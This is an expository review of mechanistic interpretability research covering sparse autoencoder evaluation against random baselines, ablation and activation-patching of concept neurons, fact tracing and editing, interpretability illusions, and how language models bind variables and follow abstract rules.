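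Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory. Many researchers relied on explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this measure on artificial activations whose features they had chosen.

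They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka requires the first part of the dictionary to give a usable reconstruction without the rest.

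When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose direction matched theirs with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The second test was more like language, in that some features were active on one input in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The most common 9% of features account for roughly 59% of all feature activity in this dataset, so a dictionary can reconstruct much of the data without the rare ones.

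Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They don't recommend it as a remedy because its advantage disappeared on real activations, where partly random versions were again competitive with the trained one.

This was also a hard test. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the other features typically shift the readout of a feature at strength 1 by about 0.44. In *SynthSAEBench*, a larger artificial dataset with 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the shift is about 0.21. However, TopK's near-perfect result when features were equally common shows that the data contained enough information to recover them.

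### Partly random autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that could learn less. They trained all of them on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first restricted version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values and trained only the encoder. The second kept the encoder's weights random and trained the thresholds and the decoder. The third could move its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

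They used three standard tests besides explained variance:

- **Interpretability.** A language model described each of 200 latents from its strongest examples. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.
- **Sparse probing.** A probe limited to one latent had to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a programming language.
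- **Causal editing.** The researchers replaced some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it thinks Parisians speak. The score averages success on the two parts.

The best partly random version scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These pairs take whichever random version did best on each test. The fuller results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are more mixed:

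| | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

No random version matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across the two models, the fully trained autoencoder did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The random encoder also did worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

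The version that started at random and stayed nearby had more freedom than its description suggests. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature with a cosine of 0.8 or better. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to something it has learned, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to the starting point to 0.95, the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The random decoder also benefited from directions drawn to match the overall spread of Gemma's activations, and from an encoder that trained freely.

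The causal editing score has a separate weakness, which is that an edit that does nothing should still score about 0.5, because it leaves both the target fact and the other facts unchanged. On Llama-3-8B, one random version explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. A narrow gap on that model is therefore very little evidence about whether the latents are meaningful.

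Given these results, a high score is not enough to conclude that an autoencoder has found a model's features. Random directions can also score well on probing because, with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Networks with random weights

Researchers can also train the autoencoder normally on a randomized language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the original weights. In others they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they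 enter the model. They also used Pythia models saved before the first training step.

Heap and colleagues scored each latent in two steps. One language model described what activated the latent, and a model then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage fit that description. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the areas under the ROC curve for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so each occurrence of "Tuesday" had a different vector. The scores then fell close to chance.

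The control suggests that the autoencoders were finding information about the input tokens. A random network still receives a consistent vector for each token, so a latent for "Tuesday" describes real information in its activations, even though that information was present without any training.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that language is already sparse when it enters the network, and random layers preserve this. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of causes and D holds their directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse causes. The other is that random layers make activations look sparser than they were. When they passed random noise through a small random network, an autoencoder could compress the output almost as sparsely as when the input had real sparse structure. They found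 some support for both and did not settle which matters more.

The interpretability score did not capture one difference between the trained and random models. A typical latent in a random network responded to only one or a few tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A readable description is therefore poor evidence of learning when the latent responds to a single word, but better evidence for a latent like the Golden Gate one, which responded to mentions of the bridge in different languages and to images of it. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in scores between trained and random models when the models were small, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

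### Better dictionaries and better tests

Some autoencoder researchers attribute the poor recovery results to current designs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, with correlations between features and hierarchies such as "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal". The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 for firing on the right inputs, while simple probes given the correct labels reached 0.974. Since the features were linear directions by construction, the shortfall must come from the autoencoders and their training.

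This is a fair objection to treating a failed autoencoder as proof that features don't exist. It can't show that language models have such features, because the researchers put the features in this data themselves. The results also depend heavily on training choices and measures. Matryoshka had the worst recovery of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues ran on the same benchmark.

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post from March 2026, describes how Anthropic's Claude raised the F1 score on the benchmark to 0.97 in a few days, partly by adapting a 2010 algorithm that refines the sparse code over several steps. The average cosine similarity between latents and their matching features rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84. Bart Bussmann reported an F1 score of 0.989 with another change, which removes latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. These improvements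 may be specific to one artificial dataset, and the first tests on language models were inconclusive.

The tests are a large part of the difficulty. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of these tests. Two of its measures, which rely on removing selected latents, got worse as autoencoders trained for longer. One of them ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

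Sparse probing did better. On artificial data, its scores rose with the true quality of the dictionary, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts the dictionary could at least partly represent. But it stopped distinguishing autoencoders well before they were perfect. With 16 latents, nearly all exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

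Chanin also repeated each test with different random seeds. For single-latent probing, two individual runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but their gap of 0.03 between the trained autoencoder and the random decoder was still not statistically significant. That could mean the two are equally good, or that the test is too noisy to detect a difference. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five, and a difference of only 0.004 is reliable. Using it on the random versions would give a much better comparison.

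Another approach is to train several autoencoders on the same activations. If a model has a fixed set of features and the method finds them, different random starts should lead to the same dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only about 30% of latents recurred across starts. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares the agreement between trained dictionaries with the agreement between random ones. With limited computing power, the similarity between trained dictionaries could stay within 1.5% of this random baseline even when reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

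Poor agreement between dictionaries makes it hard to treat any one of them as a list of the model's concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts are absent. Two dictionaries could each contain a different part of a much longer list, or split the same concept differently, as happened with the base64 latents.

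## Switching concept neurons off and on

Recordings can show that a neuron is active whenever a text mentions Texas, but not whether the model uses that neuron to answer questions about Texas. To find out, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and see whether the output changes.

### What a specific effect looks like

Suppose a researcher switches off a supposed Texas neuron, and the model's accuracy on questions about Texas falls from 90% to 40%. The change might have damaged the model in general, but that is unlikely if accuracy on questions about other states falls only from 90% to 88%. The questions about Texas might also be easier to disrupt, so the researcher should switch off random neurons that are usually about as active. The activity should match because removing a large activation disturbs the residual stream more than removing a small one, whatever the neuron represents.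 If switching off the random neurons lowers accuracy by about two points on both sets of questions, the effect is specific to the neuron and to Texas.

Few studies have included all of these comparisons, and the early disagreements in this field were largely about which ones matter.

### Whether selective neurons matter more

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether image classifiers depend more on selective units than on others. They measured selectivity as

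(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and m₂ is its average for all the other classes. The result is 0 if the unit treats all classes alike and 1 if it responds to only one. They then fixed units at zero, one at a time, and measured how much worse the network did on new images.

In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that recognises ten kinds of object, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm, though the early layers account for most of this. In a larger network trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

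Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points, so overall accuracy hardly reflects this kind of damage. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. The researchers picked the important units by how much damage their removal did, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Removing more selective units also tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class.

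Both results can be true, as Zhou and colleagues say, but their explanation works better for ImageNet than for the networks with ten classes. If one of these smaller networks lost a class completely, its overall accuracy would fall by up to ten percentage points, a drop that would be easy to notice.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons in BERT that express single facts. They gave the model sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each MLP neuron by

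w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation a, and P′ is the slope of P. They kept a neuron if, for most of the roughly nine wordings of the fact, it scored at least a fifth as high as the best neuron for that wording.

This left about four neurons per fact, out of 36,864. The number is small by design, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When the researchers chose neurons by the size of their activation instead, both changes were under 2%.

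This control rules out the possibility that any strongly active neurons would produce the same effect. But the integral above equals P(w) − P(0), which is how much the probability drops when that one neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore selected neurons for the same effect they later tested, so a large effect was almost guaranteed. The 29% drop is also relative, so if "Dublin" starts at 0.60, it ends at 0.43 and may well remain the top answer.

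Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average. The researchers also tried to rewrite facts by changing the output weights of about four neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they made the same change to random neurons.

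*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether these neurons hold knowledge. Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar and found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Changing such neurons shifted the probabilities of the answers but had only a limited effect on which answer was most likely. The researchers think the MLP layers store patterns of word use that may look like facts or grammar to us. This doesn't count against concept neurons as such, since a neuron for "singular" would still be a concept neuron.

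### Tracing and editing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers and token positions that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model operates normally and predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model no longer predicts "Seattle". The third run, a form of activation patching, repeats the noisy run but restores one internal vector to its value from the normal run, to see whether "Seattle" becomes likely again.

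Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the sentence.

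They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME, which treats an MLP's output matrix W as a memory. The pattern of neuron activations for "Space Needle" is a key k, and the vector that W returns for it is a value. To store a new value v, such as one that leads to "Paris", a simplified version of ROME changes W to

W + (v − Wk) · kᵀ / (k · k)

The new matrix returns v for the key k. For any key at right angles to k it returns what it did before, because kᵀ times that key is zero. (The full version also protects the keys that are most common in ordinary text.)

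In ROME's test on 7,500 invented facts, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. On the same test, editing knowledge neurons left the new answer more likely in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% with no edit. ROME's key is a pattern over all 6,400 neurons in a layer, so even if taken at face value, the result localises a fact to a place in the network and not to a few neurons.

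Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing a fact in GPT-J barely helped predict how well an edit to it would work, although the success of editing had looked like strong confirmation of the tracing. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model and edited each one at several different layers. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

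Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But success at nearly every layer also means that a successful edit doesn't prove where a fact is stored. If an edit at layer 6 works equally well for a fact that tracing places at layer 18, the edit is probably overriding the stored fact from another layer. This isn't hard to do, because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

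The match can be closer in other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing and editing in two models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the tracing and editing results had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. These figures compare whole layers, so they don't contradict the finding of Hase and colleagues about individual facts.

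### Personality-trait neurons

An intervention can also change what a researcher reads inside a model without changing the model's behavior. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to match each of the 60 statements in a personality questionnaire to one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. For each trait, they ranked the MLP neurons by how well their activations distinguished that trait's statements from the others. To change one trait into another, they set the new trait's neurons to very high values and the original trait's neurons to very low ones.

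The intervention covered the top 30% of neurons for each trait, or more than 4,000 neurons in one layer. In layer 16, it made a probe's output match the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, but intervening in that layer alone had almost no effect on which trait the model named. Intervening across the whole model changed the named trait as intended up to about half the time, and attempts to produce other traits often produced extraversion.

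Harada and Hamada suggest that other components counteract the change, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that the model's later layers don't rely much on these activations. A probe learns any direction that separates the 60 statements, and the researchers chose neurons that separate the same statements, so changing those neurons was likely to change the probe's output. They also report no comparison with equally large sets of random neurons. Because the model's output was a single trait name, the study doesn't show whether these neurons affect the personality a model shows in conversation.

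### Groups of neurons shared by related tasks

The most extensive recent test looks at groups of neurons that serve a particular kind of task. Brain imaging suggests that people use partly separate networks for language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, physical reasoning, and reasoning about other people's minds. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues at MIT (2026) asked whether language models divide up their neurons in a similar way. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

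Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference between its activations on the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. This product estimates the effect of activation patching without patching each neuron separately. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Then they ran the model on a different task, gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the other problem of the pair, and measured how much accuracy fell.

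| Kind of task | Overlap with same kind | Overlap with other kinds | Accuracy lost, same kind | Accuracy lost, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Overlap here is the number of neurons that two tasks share, divided by the number that belong to either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share only about 23% of their top neurons. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks of different kinds share far more neurons than expected by chance.

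The losses of accuracy are good evidence of specificity because the comparison is with neurons that matter for other tasks, which is in some ways a stricter test than using random neurons. For social reasoning, however, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Han and colleagues also ran their analysis on GPT-2, which fails at nearly all the reasoning tasks, and found a clear grouping only for language. They take this as evidence that the groups depend on the model being able to do the tasks. Similar wording explained only part of the pattern.

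Han and colleagues' controls for wording compare the wording of the problems but not of the answers. Since they measured neurons at the last token before the answer, some of the shared neurons might promote a type of answer, such as a number, instead of doing the reasoning. The parallel with the brain is also looser than the title suggests. Han and colleagues say that many of these tasks have never been tested in brain scanners, and that they assigned the tasks to brain networks based on what each network is generally thought to do.

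### When other components compensate

A network can lose an important neuron without any visible change in its output. Suppose neuron A normally has an activation of 1 on questions about Texas, a later neuron B computes ReLU(1 − A), and the score for "Austin" is A + B. B is then normally 0, and the score is 1. If a researcher sets A to 0, B rises to 1 and the score is still 1. The researcher would conclude that A does nothing, although A supplies the whole score in normal use. Recordings would never reveal B as a Texas neuron, because its activation is 0 on normal questions about Texas.

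Real networks do something like this. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. Simply duplicating units has the same result, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy between units can make ablating single units misleading. Removing units in groups, as Zhou and colleagues did, helps only if the group includes the backups.

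### Activations that the network never produces

Ablation can also do too much damage. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 3 and 5 in normal use, and a later neuron fires only when that activation falls below 2. Setting the first neuron to zero switches on the later one, which normally never fires. The output may then go wrong because the later neuron fired, rather than because the network lost something it needed.

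Setting a neuron to its average activation isn't always safer than setting it to zero. Morcos and colleagues found that using the average did more damage than using zero in their network for recognizing ten kinds of object. If a neuron is usually inactive and occasionally very active, its average may be a value it rarely takes.

Han and colleagues used activations from a similar problem for this reason, and compared all three methods in one model. Replacing the activations of the top neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 points with activations from the similar problem, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with averages. Activations from the similar problem had the largest effect because they push the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing information. All three methods gave the same overall pattern, but the size of the effect depended a lot on the replacement.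 Even activations from a real problem can create a combination that wouldn't normally occur, since the patched network has some activations from one problem and the rest from another.

### Waking a dormant path

Researchers often patch a direction instead of a whole neuron or layer, because a concept may be spread over many neurons. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that patching a direction can produce a convincing effect through a path that the network doesn't normally use.

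Here is a small version of their argument. A layer has three neurons, with activations (1, 0, 1) for Texas and (−1, 0, −1) for California. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it is 1 for Texas and −1 for California. The first neuron tracks the state but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is always zero. Only the third does the work. A researcher now runs the model on Texas and copies in various parts of the California run:

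| What the researcher copies | Resulting activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The patch in the last row appears to succeed completely, but it sets the second neuron to −1, a value it never takes in normal use, and leaves the third neuron at its value for Texas. Along the direction (1, 1, 0), the first two neurons average 0.5 for Texas and −0.5 for California, so the patch subtracts 1 from both. This carries information about the state from the first neuron to the second, which passes it to the output.

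One check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. This leaves (0, 1, 0), the second neuron alone, and patching that has no effect. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models. They also connected the illusion to edits like ROME, which may explain why editing a fact can succeed in layers where tracing shows little effect. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the conclusion in a reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The arithmetic of the example is not in dispute, so a successful patch along a direction needs this kind of check before it counts as evidence of how the network normally works.

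### The Donkey Kong transistor

An ablation can avoid all these problems and still give a poor idea of what a component does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

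Nearly half of the transistors made no difference when removed, and about as many were necessary for all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. The engineers who designed this processor know that it has no transistors for Donkey Kong. Each transistor is part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and the games differ in which operations they need and when. Yet a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong has a specific effect by the standard at the start of this section, since the other games still run and removing most other transistors doesn't have the same result.

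Tests on more games would probably have shown that many of these transistors matter for several games. Similarly, neurons that affect arithmetic but not grammar might carry out a more general operation that the arithmetic tasks happen to need and the grammar tasks don't. To find out, researchers have to determine what a component computes from its inputs, as well as which tasks fail without it.

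## Experiments with abstract rules and variables

A program that reverses a list works whatever the list contains, because its instructions refer to variables instead of particular values. Finding even a very clear concept neuron doesn't show that a language model can use variables in this way. To look for variables, researchers give models tasks with arbitrary or interchangeable words, so that the model has to keep track of each word's role.

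### Binding with a distributed code

To represent "Mary loves John", a network must record who loves whom as well as the two names. Subject and object are roles, and Mary and John are their fillers. Linking each filler to its role is called binding. Smolensky's tensor product does this by multiplication.

Suppose the subject role is (1, 1), the object role is (1, −1), Mary is (1, 2) and John is (3, 1). To bind Mary to the subject role, we multiply each number in her vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a matrix with two rows. We do the same for John and the object role, and then add the two matrices:

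| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Mary as subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| John as object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |

The network stores only the sum. To find the subject, we multiply each row by (1, 1), number by number, and add the products. This gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role's vector, gives (1, 2), the vector for Mary. To find the object, we use (1, −1) and get 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2. Dividing by 2 again gives (3, 1), the vector for John.

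The recovery is exact because the two roles are at right angles, so each filler cancels out when we recover the other. All four numbers in the sum depend on both names, so this is a distributed code. Reversing the sign of the second column swaps subject and object, whatever the two names are. For "John loves Mary", this changes the rows from (4, 2) and (3, −1) to (4, −2) and (3, 1).

Roles don't have to be at right angles. *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (2018) describes the general method, which reads out each filler with a separate "unbinding" vector. The readout is exact as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others, so with two numbers per role, there can be only two roles. If we added a third role at (1, 0), each of the other two readouts would also include half of its filler, much like the interference in superposition.

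A role can also be a bound pair, as in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016). Binding "subject" to "first clause" would let a network record which clause each name belongs to, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenges. However, each level of nesting multiplies the size of the code.

Their other challenge was that Mary-as-subject and Mary-as-object might be unrelated units with similar labels. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by fitting tensor products to the vectors inside trained networks. They left some pairs out of the fitting, such as the letter C in third place, and tested the fitted equation on lists that contained those pairs. If a network stored every pair as a separate unit, the equation could place the letters from the unseen pairs only by chance, and with three such letters it would be right one time in six. It usually did much better than that, both for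 small networks that rearrange letters and for the vectors that seven language models produce at the full stop after a list or sentence. For the language models, a separately trained network read out the words, so this result shows what the vectors contain but not whether the models use it. McCoy and colleagues also don't claim that the networks compute tensor products.

### Binding IDs

In a transformer, each token has its own vector, so the model could bind two tokens more simply, by giving them matching labels. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of this in Meta's LLaMA models and in the Pythia family. A typical text placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked for Bob's city. They proposed that the vector at each name or country is a sum:

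content + binding ID

Alice and France get the ID for the first pair, and Bob and Thailand get the ID for the second. To answer the question, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

To isolate the IDs, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the vectors for second and first countries over 500 samples. The countries themselves should average out, leaving the difference between the two IDs. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should then swap their IDs. They did the same for names and measured how often the model still answered according to the original text:

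| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. An intervention that only damaged the model would have produced chance accuracy, about 50%. Swapping both sets of IDs restored the right answers, so the answer depends on whether the IDs match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

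The IDs also seem largely independent of the subject matter. In texts with three pairs, IDs taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own IDs and 31% for random vectors. But IDs from a task with short biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

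Unlike a program's variables, binding IDs lie in a continuous space, and the model confuses pairs whose IDs are close together. This could make long lists difficult, and Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models do have trouble looking items up by their place in a long list.

Researchers took the vector at the end of a question about one list and patched it into the model's run on another list. Suppose the question is what Ann loves, and in the first list Ann is second and loves pie. In the second list, Joe is second and loves jam, Ann loves ale and Pete loves pie. The model would answer "jam" if the vector carries a position, "ale" if it carries Ann's name, and "pie" if it points directly to the answer. With 20 groups of items, position determined the answer near the start and end of the list, but it explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle.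 Many of the remaining answers were items close to the position the vector carried. The other two mechanisms partly compensated, and a mixture of all three closely predicted the model's output. Symbolic systems also look things up by name, so that mechanism isn't evidence against variables. The imprecise position is harder to reconcile with them, because a program's pointer to the tenth item always returns the tenth item.

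### A three-stage circuit in Llama

To follow an abstract rule, a model must also work out which role supplies the answer. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* with two rules. In ABA the third item repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. Each prompt had two complete examples and then an incomplete one, all made of random tokens so that associations between particular tokens wouldn't help. For example, an ABA prompt could contain "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and then "ks ixe", for which the answer is "ks". Llama-3.1 70B, a language model with 80 layers, answered correctly 95% of the time.

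Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds the answer in three stages:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work at the third item of each example. They attend to the earlier item that is the same token, but copy its place in the example instead of the token. This marks the third item with a variable, A for "same as the first" or B for "same as the second".
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items, read the variables there and predict which variable comes next.
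3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use the predicted variable to find the right item in the incomplete example, and copy its token.

An ordinary induction head copies the token at the position it finds, whereas a symbol abstraction head finds a matching token and copies its position.

It is hard to tell whether a head's output carries a variable or the token that currently fills it, because both lead to the same answer. Yang and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts. Here is a version with ordinary words:

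| Prompt | Complete examples | Incomplete example | Answer | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | dog cat dog, sun map sun | pen cup | pen | A (first item) |
| Different rule | cat dog dog, map sun sun | cup pen | pen | B (second item) |
| Different order | dog cat dog, sun map sun | cup pen | cup | A (first item) |

Suppose we copy a head's output from the "different rule" prompt into the original. If the output carries the token "pen", the answer stays the same, but if it carries the variable B, the answer should shift towards "cup". If we copy from the "different order" prompt instead, an output that carries the variable A changes nothing, while one that carries the token "cup" shifts the answer towards that word.

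The mediation score measures this shift:

(cup − pen, after patching) − (cup − pen, before patching)

where each word stands for the score that the model gives it as the next token. If patching lowers "pen" from 9 to 8.5 and raises "cup" from 5 to 5.5, the mediation score is (−3) − (−4) = 1, but the model still answers "pen". Single heads in Llama scored up to roughly 1, so each was contributing to the answer and not necessarily deciding it.

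A small share of the heads had significant scores, and these heads appeared in the predicted order. Variables had an effect at the third items in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers, while tokens had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. The attention patterns also fit the proposal. For example, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts.

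Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across prompts. If the outputs represent variables, two prompts with the same variable should produce similar outputs even when their tokens differ. This was mostly true of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, although their outputs also carried some information about the tokens. The retrieval heads' outputs were similar mainly when the token was the same. A probe trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on entirely different tokens, so part of the heads' output represents the variable in the same way whichever token fills it.

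In the ablation tests, the researchers removed heads of one kind at a time, starting with those that had the highest mediation scores. The probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero. When they removed random heads, or low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. This is strong evidence that the model needs the high-scoring heads for this task, but it doesn't show that the heads are used only for abstract rules.

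The symbolic induction heads probably serve other tasks too. Their mediation scores had a correlation of 0.86 with a measure of which heads produce function vectors, but only 0.11 with a standard measure of ordinary induction heads. A function vector is an internal summary of a task that the model has picked up from examples. Injecting one can make a model give the opposite of each word it reads, for instance. So the symbolic induction heads may be a general mechanism for learning from examples, which carries a variable in this case.

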